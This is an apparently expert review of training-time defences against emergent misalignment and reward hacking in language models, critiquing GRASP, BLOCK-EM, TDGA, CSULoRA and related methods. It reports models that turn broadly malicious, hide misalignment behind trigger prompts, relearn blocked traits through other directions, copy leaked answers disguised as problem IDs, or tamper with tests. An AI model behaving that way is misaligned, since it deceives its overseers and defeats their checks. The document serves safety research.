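In the last row of the table, the adapter could write only within the few directions of the persona subspace, and 11.5% of its answers were still misaligned. Writing to this subspace is enough to produce some misalignment, but isn't necessary for it.

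This null result doesn't refute GRASP, mainly because GRASP would not have used these directions. GRASP uses the largest direction of an actual weight update, whereas Nadaf took directions from activations and assumed that they would also matter as outputs of the weights. Nadaf's directions seem to account for little of the updates, so blocking them should change little. In the published misaligned adapters, their subspace accounted for about 0.3% of the weight change. If that is a share of the squared size, 12 random directions would account for almost as much (12/5,120, or 0.23%).

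Nadaf likewise says these directions overlap with the misalignment direction in the weights about as much as chance would produce. But that measurement comes from an earlier version of the experiment whose raw data no longer exist, and Nadaf declines to use it as a test. The 0.3% figure is better evidence, and it fits the earlier estimate that the largest output direction in Drake and Eberstadt's adapters is almost perpendicular to their misalignment direction.

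The paper's activation experiments trained all seven types of matrix and its gradient experiments only two, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of where the projection acts. This difference probably matters less than the choice of directions, since the naive models in both settings reached similar misalignment rates.

Directions taken from activations can work when projected out of gradients. One example is v-ref, the labelled direction that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared with GRASP's, which kept misalignment low for one epoch. Unlike the directions that failed, v-ref came from a model that had already learned the trait.

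### A ban on writing where misaligned models write

Another of Nadaf's experiments is closer to GRASP, because its directions come from weight updates. Nadaf took three published misaligned adapters, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. An SVD of each adapter's output factors in the middle layers gave four leading directions. Combining these produced eight output directions shared by the three models, which Nadaf calls the write core. Nadaf then trained a new adapter on reckless financial advice with the same kind of projection as before, but using the write core in place of the persona subspace. The projection again covered only the two types of matrix that write to the residual stream, 96 matrices in all.

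This time the directions clearly mattered to the update. Without a constraint, 17.1% of the squared size of the B matrices lay in the write core, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. The projection reduced this to 0.08%, so training didn't reintroduce the directions.

Nadaf measured the effect mainly with a log-probability margin. For each of 195 test items, the margin is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length.

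| Constraint | Misalignment margin | Judged misaligned | Bad-character margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −34.61 | 22.6% | 9.31 |
| Write core | −35.15 | 20.9% | 3.50 |
| Random core | −34.76 | – | 9.56 |

The write-core constraint lowered the misalignment margin by 0.541, which reduces the odds of the misaligned text by about 42%. Using eight random directions instead lowered the margin by 0.149, which reduces the odds by about 14%. The evidence for this modest effect is weak. Each version had one training run, and when Nadaf treated items with the same question as a single observation, the one-sided p-value was 0.052. The judged rate fell by 1.7 points, which is within sampling error for 700 answers per model, and Nadaf didn't have the random version judged.

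The harm was much larger than the benefit. The last column measures how much more likely the model is to produce a capable portrayal of a bad character, such as a villain's dialogue or an explanation of malware, than a refusal. It fell by 5.8, which reduces the odds of such text by a factor of more than 300. Projecting out random directions caused no such drop. GRASP is supposed to preserve this ability, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't test for it. The two margins are constructed similarly, and both fall when a model becomes less likely to write like a bad author, so the small drop in misalignment could be a by-product of the large drop in role-playing.

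Nadaf concludes from the two gradient experiments that the choice of subspace determines whether a projection has an effect. That may be right, but the judged rates are weak evidence for it because one fell by 0.1 points and the other by 1.7, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The contrast depends on the margin, which the paper doesn't report for the persona subspace.

This experiment is more worrying for GRASP than the null result. The write core comes from the leading directions of real updates, one of them from a model trained on the same kind of data. The projection blocked those directions for every input, and misalignment barely fell. Several differences could still explain why GRASP did better. It takes its directions from a naive run on exactly the same data, uses a separate pair for each matrix instead of eight directions for the whole network, and acts on all seven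 types of matrix. Its top direction also held about half of the squared size of the medical adapter, compared with 17.1% for the write core. No experiment yet shows which of these differences matters.

### A direct comparison

A fair test would compare two sources of directions and two places to remove them, using the same model, dataset and trainable matrices throughout. The directions would come either from the frozen model's activations, as in Nadaf's experiments, or from the top singular vectors of a naive adapter. For each set, one run would remove the directions from the activations and another would remove them from the gradients, at the same layers. Published experiments cover all four combinations, but no single study covers more than three.

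The projections would also have to match, because otherwise a difference between hooks and gradients could reflect how much each one blocks. An activation hook removes everything along u, so the matching gradient projection is the output-side one, applied at the matrices that write to the residual stream. GRASP's rank-1 version should be an additional condition, applied first at those matrices and then at all seven types.

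Insecure code would be a better task than reckless advice, because a judge can score the code for vulnerabilities without using the alignment score. Each version should train to the same task score rather than for the same number of epochs, because GRASP learns more slowly. The random control directions should account for the same share of the activations, or of the naive update, as the directions they replace. Each version would need several training runs because the misalignment rates are so low.

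Every model trained with hooks should also be tested with the hooks on and off. If the gradient-projected models remained misaligned and their activations moved as far along u as the naive model's, the shift would probably be coming through the frozen matrices, and GRASP would need activation hooks to block it. If both methods worked with directions from the naive adapter but only the hooks worked with directions from the frozen model, the source of the directions would explain most of the current disagreement.

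## Can the unwanted behaviour return?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked one adapter for leakage and found that GRASP had kept the chosen directions almost entirely out of the update. But the model may be able to learn the trait without those directions. When they projected out a labelled direction for comparison, the trait had returned by the second epoch.

A trait can also return without more training on the same data. A model that answers ordinary questions well may misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data, and a model with edited weights may revert to its earlier behaviour after only a small further change. These failures need separate tests, because passing one is weak evidence that the model would pass the others.

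### Other routes to a lower loss

Projection limits which updates the optimiser can make, but it doesn't change the loss function. If the trait still helps the model predict the training answers, the gradient keeps pushing the model towards it along the directions that haven't been projected out.

An invented example shows how long the behaviour might take to return. Suppose a trait of strength t gives a loss of ½(1 − t)², so training pushes t towards 1. The model can build the trait through a main route a or a weaker route b, with t = a + 0.1b. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the main route alone brings the trait to half strength in about 69 steps. If the developer blocks a, the gradient for b is a tenth as large, and each unit of b adds only a tenth as much to the trait. Reaching half strength therefore takes 100 times as long, or about 6,900 steps, so the projection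 would appear completely successful in a short run.

Suppose there are 20 weak routes instead of one. Together they bring the trait to half strength in about 350 steps, only five times as long as the main route takes. If nothing is blocked, the main route still supplies 83% of the trait, so the naive update has one dominant direction and barely shows the alternatives. AdamW rescales small gradients, which would probably shorten the delay further.

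The trait doesn't have to return. In the example, only the trait can lower the loss, but a real model might learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code and otherwise stay as it was. This would predict the training answers just as well, so training would push the model less and less towards a general persona. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anna Soligo's group, who found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct representations and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. So a narrow solution exists, but blocking one direction of the broad solution doesn't guarantee that training will find the narrow one.

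### Penalties that training got around

A developer can also discourage a trait by adding a loss penalty that grows as the model's activations move along the trait's direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues tried this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the penalty failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions during training.

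Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied this kind of failure in *BLOCK-EM*. They worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features, applied after layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. They compared the original model with one fine-tuned on bad financial advice and shortlisted the features whose activity had changed most. From these, they kept 20 that could cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one.

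During a new fine-tune, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ its activity in the frozen copy. For a feature that falls with misalignment, z and z₀ swap places. A constant λ sets the weight of the total penalty in the loss. Like GRASP, the method leaves the pretrained level of each feature alone and blocks only new movement, but it needs a misaligned model and a judge to choose the features.

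The penalty worked well for one epoch. After ordinary training on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With λ = 1,000, this fell to 21%, and the model gave bad financial advice about as reliably as it did after ordinary training. Averaged over six kinds of training data, λ = 13,000 removed 93% of the misalignment and reduced performance on the trained task by about 4%. Penalising random features instead did not produce this reduction in misalignment.

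With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two epochs with λ = 3,000, about 32% of the answers were misaligned, though this figure is only roughly comparable with those for one epoch because the longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again, and using a soft penalty instead of a strict constraint probably didn't cause the failure.

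Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return of misalignment: the features might have changed their meaning, the later layers might have rebuilt the trait after the blocked layer, or the trait might have moved to other directions at or before layer 20. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations accurately, which is mild evidence against the first explanation. Misalignment also returned when they froze all the layers after layer 20, so it didn't depend on training those layers.

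They then tested the relapsed model while replacing its layer-20 activations for each generated word with those of the original model. This eliminated the misalignment, so the later layers could not produce it alone. However, the replacement also undid nearly everything else the first 20 layers had learned, so the test shows roughly where the misalignment was but not which directions held it.

A second search for features, this time in the relapsed model, gives better evidence for new directions. The 20 best features could still cause and reduce misalignment, with an average effect about 0.6 times that of the original set. Blocking old and new features together kept misalignment lower in every epoch. But the combined set had 100 features, and larger sets generally blocked more misalignment even in short runs. Comparing it with a set of 100 features chosen without using the relapsed model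 would show how much the new ones mattered.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of blocked features from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply only at about 13. Blocking just the three features added at that point did little, so the drop seems to have required the whole group. This suggests that blocking a single direction in a single layer would be easy to get around. It doesn't directly contradict GRASP's assumption that a persona has one direction, since several features can be parts of one direction and GRASP blocks a separate direction at every matrix.

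A developer could add the second search to GRASP. They would compute the top singular directions of the GRASP adapter, test whether those directions carry the trait, and train once more with both the old and new directions projected out. Each round would add another full training run and risk removing more of what the model learns for the task.

### Misalignment behind a prompt

The training loss measures the model's answers only on the training prompts, so a model that is malicious everywhere can have the same loss as one that is malicious only in conversations resembling the training data. Test questions about boredom or historical dinner guests would reveal malice only in the first model.

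Dubiński and colleagues looked for this difference after three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad trait. In one experiment, they trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. In others, they trained on insecure code and, at test time, added a system prompt that told the model to put its answer in a Python string.

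| Training | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
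| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The clearest result comes from the mixed datasets, where a small share of harmless chat nearly eliminated misalignment on the standard questions but left the models badly misaligned when the prompt looked like a coding task. Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better. It left 0.41% misalignment, which came from two of the eight questions.

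Inoculation prompting left less predictable triggers. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that a developer who knew the original prompt might not think to test.

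Dubiński and colleagues did not test GRASP, CAFT or any other projection method. They also did not test steering during training, or penalties that keep the model's outputs close to the original model's. So their results show that a clean score on standard questions can be misleading, but not whether this happens with GRASP.

GRASP might do better than mixing in harmless chat examples. Those examples raise the loss of a model that is malicious in ordinary conversation, so training on them directly favours a model that confines the trait to code. GRASP adds no such examples, and its projection applies at every training step, whatever the prompt contains. However, with the rank-1 version, training can still link another feature of coding prompts to the same output, and the usual eight questions might never activate that feature.

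### Nudging an edited model

Some developers might prefer to edit a finished model because this avoids a second training run. Nadaf tried three such edits, using the persona directions from the frozen model. Nadaf again measured the effects as log-probability margins and did not have the edited models generate answers.

Nadaf tried to remove a model's standing bad character without removing its ability to portray one on request. Nadaf took a direction for the standing character, removed its overlap with the direction for portrayal, and projected the remainder out of six weight matrices. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23, while the margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the edit spared the useful ability.

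Another edit subtracted the persona part, about 0.3% of the weight change, from three published misaligned adapters. Each adapter had raised the misalignment margin by about 30, and the subtraction lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15, at most 0.5% of the rise. We would expect about that much from deleting such a small part of the update, so we can infer little from it about GRASP, whose chosen directions make up about half of the medical adapter.

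The sharpest test measured how strongly an edited model must be steered before it shows the unwanted behaviour. Nadaf projected up to 12 persona directions out of the outputs of six matrices in the original model, which had never been misaligned. Nadaf then added the main persona direction to the activations in increasing doses, measured as a fraction of the activations' typical size. If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should have needed a larger dose than the unedited one.

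| Model | Direction added | Dose at which the margin clearly rose | Rise per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Random | Not reached by 0.30 | 1.1 |

The edited model needed the same dose as the original and responded slightly more strongly. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model's activations, about 97% of the result lay inside the space the edit had cleared.

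The model wasn't trained after the edit, so the persona can't have grown back, although Nadaf describes it as having re-formed. The edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream. The other 90 could still write along the cleared directions, which would explain the 97%. The result for the dose is also unsurprising, because the test added the persona direction straight to the residual stream and the edit hadn't changed how later layers respond to it. The experiment is good evidence that clearing a direction from a few matrices doesn't remove it from the model, but it is weaker evidence about edits that cover the whole network.

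A dose of 0.15 also marks a shift in probabilities rather than visible misbehaviour. When Nadaf had the original model generate answers, only 0.3% were misaligned at this dose, compared with 45.4% at 0.30. The paper is inconsistent about whether the edited model's margin crossed the threshold for a trigger prompt without any added direction. It did according to the main text, but not according to the appendix.

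Adding the persona direction should still bring out misalignment in a GRASP model, because GRASP deliberately preserves the pretrained model's representation of the trait. The result therefore has to be interpreted differently for GRASP, by comparing the dose required with the dose required before fine-tuning. If the GRASP model required a smaller dose, training would have moved it closer to the trait without the standard questions detecting the change.

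### What GRASP's three epochs rule out

The best evidence that GRASP resists a relapse is the insecure-code experiment, where misalignment stayed at zero in the third epoch while the task score kept rising. With the labelled direction, misalignment returned within two epochs on the same model and data, so this setup can produce a relapse and the eight questions can detect it. GRASP also kept working for longer than BLOCK-EM, which had failed badly by the end of its second epoch on a dataset of similar size.

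The comparison with BLOCK-EM is less favourable to GRASP than the number of epochs suggests. Bad financial advice made 40% of the Llama model's answers misaligned in BLOCK-EM's experiment, whereas naive training on insecure code made only 4.0% of coherent answers misaligned in GRASP's. The pressure towards the trait may therefore have been much weaker in GRASP's experiment. GRASP's medical and political models trained for only one epoch, and BLOCK-EM also looked successful after one epoch.

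The main text of the GRASP paper reports no training beyond three epochs, no trigger prompts and no later fine-tuning without projection. Testing longer training would take the least compute on the 1.5-billion-parameter medical model. If misalignment rose above 0.5% in later epochs while the projected directions stayed out of the adapter, the model would be learning the trait along other directions, as in BLOCK-EM. The Python-string template is an obvious first trigger prompt to try on the coding model, with a separate check for answers that are merely code. The template should also be tested on the naive model and on one trained on secure code, since the format alone may change how a judge scores the answers.

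GRASP's constraint ends with the training run, so anyone who later trains the model on the same kind of data without projection lets the optimiser use the blocked directions again. The model may then become misaligned faster than the original model would, since it has already learned the task and the persona may be the main thing left to learn. An experimenter could test this by training both models on insecure code without projection and measuring misalignment every few steps. Training a second copy of the GRASP model on harmless data would show whether misalignment returns only when the new data favour it.

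## Can updates be tied to trusted directions instead?

GRASP blocks only one link per matrix, so the model may still learn the trait another way. The reverse strategy is to restrict updates to directions from a source the developer trusts, or to favour those directions. The developer then doesn't have to identify the shortcut, or even know that the data contain one.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the trusted directions from brief training on clean data. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the safety training a model received before release, and uses them to correct a finished adapter. *OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2026) uses similar algebra to keep updates away from the largest directions of the pretrained weights, but the aim is to prevent forgetting.

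| Method | Reference | Treatment of the update | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | A naive fine-tune on the same data | Removes the reference's top direction | An extra training run |
| Trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA) | A short fine-tune on clean data | Keeps only the reference's top K output directions | Clean examples |
| CSULoRA | The difference between an aligned model and its base version | Keeps the part within the reference's main directions and shrinks the rest | The weights of both versions |
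| OPLoRA | The pretrained weights | Removes the reference's top k directions on both sides | The pretrained weights |

TDGA requires developers to find data without the shortcut instead of identifying the shortcut itself. If the supposedly clean examples contain the shortcut, the method will protect it. Still, a developer can check or write a few hundred examples by hand, which is rarely possible for a whole training set. For insecure code, the educational dataset might serve as the clean data.

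### Keeping K output directions

TDGA begins with a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. Deng and colleagues compute the SVD of the resulting change in each weight matrix and make the top K output vectors the columns of a matrix U. Each direction gets a weight in proportion to its singular value:

αᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K)

During reinforcement learning, the program replaces the gradient G with

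G′ = UΛUᵀG

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Suppose a matrix has three outputs and two inputs, and the trusted directions are the first two outputs, with singular values of 3 and 1. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25.

| | First row | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 5 |
| G′ | 3, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0, 0 |

TDGA removes the third row, even though it had the largest gradients, because it isn't a trusted output. It also scales down the other two rows, which an ordinary projection would leave unchanged.

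This is far stricter than GRASP's formula, which removes a single dimension of the gradient. In a matrix with 2,048 outputs, TDGA with K = 1 keeps only one dimension. With plain gradient descent, the whole update then has the form uaᵀ, with u fixed and only a trained, which makes it a rank-1 LoRA adapter with a frozen B. But Deng and colleagues don't constrain the input side, so training can still connect a trusted output to any input feature, including one that gives away the answer.

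Their paper never mentions adapters, and the formula uses the gradient of a whole weight matrix, so they probably trained the full weights. They also don't name the optimiser, which matters because Adam moves part of the update outside the trusted direction. With K = 1, every entry of G′ is a product uᵢgⱼ. Adam's rescaling of each entry cancels the size of uᵢ and keeps only its sign, so every step changes the weights along a vector of plus and minus ones instead of u. If the entries of u are roughly normally distributed, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.8, so about 36% of the update's squared size lies outside the trusted direction. Adam also restores the steps to about their usual length, although the projection removed most of the gradient.

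Deng and colleagues expect a few directions to be enough because reinforcement learning tends to change weights in a regular way. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026), which studies training on problems with checkable answers, reports that the size of the update's leading component changes almost linearly in most matrices (R² above 0.98). In their own experiments, Deng and colleagues compared the top output direction after 20 steps with the one after 80. The average cosine was around 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned to cheat. In a few layers of the cheating run, it was below 0.1.

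The cheating run changed its behaviour between those two steps, so it isn't surprising that its direction changed too. The comparison also doesn't show that a supervised warm-up finds the direction that clean reinforcement learning would have taken. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it does, finding that supervised fine-tuning mainly changes the most influential pretrained weights, while reinforcement learning tends to avoid them.

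### An answer disguised as a problem number

The test setting comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). They put the correct answer in front of each maths problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. A model can earn the full reward by copying the number and writing plausible reasoning around it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the number with a wrong one, a model trained this way failed.

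Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 such problems and held out 1,498. They measured the reward with the loophole in place (the proxy reward) and without it (the true reward). They also tried two methods that make training smoother. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The table gives the true reward.

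| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the proxy reward reached nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, and after two epochs the model solved none of the problems without the loophole. The projected models still solved slightly more than half. But a score of exactly zero suggests that the test may have put a misleading number where the answer used to be, since a model that had only stopped improving at maths should still get some easy problems right.

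The protection lasted longest with K = 1. The model had not reached the cheating regime after 400 steps, whereas with K = 5 or 10 it did so at about step 200. The batch settings imply 2,048 answers per step (256 problems with eight answers each), so an epoch takes about 95 steps. Two epochs would then end around step 190, just before the model began to cheat with K = 5 or 10. The last column of the table therefore makes those two settings look safer than they are.

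According to Deng and colleagues, a larger K gives the model more freedom to learn the task. Peak scores rise with K, from 0.522 to 0.541, but scores after two epochs do not. If the evaluation used all 1,498 held-out problems, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.036 between two models. A small K could plausibly hurt performance, but these results don't establish that it does.

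A harder task might show the cost more clearly. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tied models to a trusted reference in a different way, by penalising changes in the output probabilities relative to the original model. The penalty curbed emergent misalignment, but the models then performed poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required very different behaviour from before. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could already do maths, so it may have needed little room to improve. (All of the runs by Deng and colleagues also included a weak version of this penalty, which evidently did not prevent cheating.)

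### Protection or slower learning?

The peak true reward was 0.505 with ordinary training and 0.541 with the best projection. The gap of 0.036 is about as large as chance could produce, and the comparison favours the projected runs because they had more time to reach a high score before any collapse. So it isn't clear that TDGA improved the model's maths beyond the peak of ordinary training, and it mainly kept the model from losing that ability.

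Slower learning could explain much of this. Suppose the projection only stretched the ordinary training curve by a factor of four, so that cheating took over at step 200 instead of step 50. With K = 10, the model scored 0.532 after one epoch and 0.510 after two, so it stayed near its peak for about 95 steps. Those would correspond to about 24 steps of ordinary training. The ordinary model could easily have stayed near its peak for that long before it learned to cheat, so the results in the table don't rule out a mere delay. If supervised learning and reinforcement learning do change different parts of the weights, we would expect a constraint from a supervised warm-up to slow reinforcement learning down.

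Plotting the true reward against the proxy reward, instead of against time, would be a useful test. If projection only slows training, the projected and ordinary models should follow the same curve, but if it protects against the shortcut, the projected model should reach a higher true reward at the same proxy reward. Deng and colleagues also didn't report a run with a lower learning rate, or one with K directions from an untrusted source. Directions from a warm-up on cheating solutions would be a better control than random ones, because random directions may be bad for learning anything. If directions from cheating solutions delayed cheating as much as the trusted ones, the clean data would not be the reason for TDGA's success.

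Early stopping is another alternative. A developer with clean problems could test the ordinary model on them every few steps and stop training when the score begins to fall. In this experiment, that would have given a true reward of about 0.505 in a fraction of the training time.

### Safety training as the reference

CSULoRA needs no clean task data or further training. Many developers publish both a base model and an aligned version, which has learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues subtract the base weights from the aligned weights and find the main output and input directions of the difference. They keep enough directions to cover 95% of the difference's squared size.

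They then split the adapter's update at each matrix into four blocks. One block uses trusted directions on both sides, two use them on only one side, and the last doesn't use them at all. CSULoRA leaves the fully trusted block alone and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1/(1 + E_b/(E_trusted + 0.05E_total))

where E_b is the squared size of the block in question. Suppose the fully trusted block has a squared size of 10, the two mixed blocks 20 each, and the last block 50. The mixed blocks then shrink to 43% of their length and the last to 23%. The formula comes from minimising the change to the adapter plus a penalty on each untrusted block, and the penalty is stronger for blocks that are large compared with the trusted one. The method is a softer version of *Safe LoRA* (2024), which fully projects updates that are too dissimilar to the alignment difference.

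Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 instruction-following examples mixed with 1,000 harmful ones. They measured safety as the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse, and usefulness as accuracy on a test of detailed instructions.

| Model | Version | Harmful requests not refused | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before fine-tuning | 2.69% | 73.57% |
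| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Ordinary LoRA | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Safe LoRA | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| Gemma-3-4B | CSULoRA | 1.35% | 85.78% |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models to slightly above their rate before fine-tuning, though the difference for Llama is only five of 520 requests. It kept all of the gain in instruction accuracy for Gemma and 60% of it for Llama. The safety measure is based on a search for typical refusal phrases, so it doesn't show how harmful the other answers are.

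The choice of task probably helped CSULoRA. The difference between a base model and its aligned version includes what the model learned about following instructions, so the trusted directions should suit an instruction-following task well. CSULoRA might remove more of what the model learns from a task that has little to do with its earlier alignment training.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the directions, because CSULoRA shrinks most updates whatever they contain. Suppose an adapter has no particular relation to the alignment difference, and the trusted directions span a quarter of the dimensions on each side. The four blocks then hold about 6%, 19%, 19% and 56% of the squared size, and the formula shrinks the whole update to 36% of its length. Multiplying an ordinary adapter by 0.36 might restore many refusals too. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared CSULoRA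 with five other safety methods but not with this simple scaling.

The evidence against the underlying assumption is fairly strong. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned Llama and Qwen models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main alignment directions. This made the maths model better at maths, and the harmful model more harmful, than keeping the part along random directions that held as much of the update. When they instead removed the alignment directions from a model trained on a mixture of both, its maths declined faster than when they removed random directions, while its harmfulness fell at a similar rate. They conclude that any change along the alignment directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether good or bad.

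*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) seems to contradict this, finding that safety training with LoRA produces updates nearly at right angles to the main directions of the model's existing weights. But that only suggests that developers can add safety without disturbing much of what the model already knows. A correction like CSULoRA requires harmful and useful new learning to take different directions, which the paper doesn't show. These experiments also concern refusals, and don't test whether alignment directions exclude a hidden persona or a political slant.

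### Protecting the pretrained weights

In OPLoRA, Xiong and Xie protect the top k singular directions of the pretrained matrix W₀, with k = 16 or 128, by defining the update as

ΔW = (I − U_kU_kᵀ)BA(I − V_kV_kᵀ)

Subspace Tuning projects gradients in the same two-sided way, but it builds the projection into the model, so the optimiser can't undo it. In the matrix that Xiong and Xie checked, with k = 128, about 0.3% of the update's squared size remained in the protected output directions because they had computed those directions only approximately.

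They tested whether models forget other skills while learning a new one. After training on commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B scored 29.9% on maths, 20.4% on code and 43.6% on reading comprehension with k = 128, compared with 29.1%, 20.2% and 43.1% for ordinary LoRA. With k = 16, all three scores were identical to LoRA's. The benefit was larger in some other cases, such as after training on maths, when accuracy on a set of easy science questions was 67.3% instead of 62.2%. Training took about 19% longer.

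OPLoRA doesn't target shortcuts. It computes the protected directions without using the new data, so they are the same whether the data contain recipes or malicious code. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, even k = 128 leaves 94% of the update's dimensions free, and a new persona could develop there. The constraint might happen to block a trait that depends on a protected direction, but Xiong and Xie didn't test this.

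### Sending cheating to a separate adapter

Gradient routing uses a detector instead of a trusted reference. The contrast-pair study used a direction as its detector, whereas Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a program that flagged one kind of cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by tampering with the test. Training on flagged answers changed only a separate adapter, made of extra neurons rather than LoRA matrices. After the researchers deleted this adapter at the end of training, the model cheated 1.6% of the time, down from 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and solved 79.2% of the puzzles, up from 60.2%. Other kinds of cheating, all of which the detector missed, did not become more common, but someone still had to know of one kind in advance.
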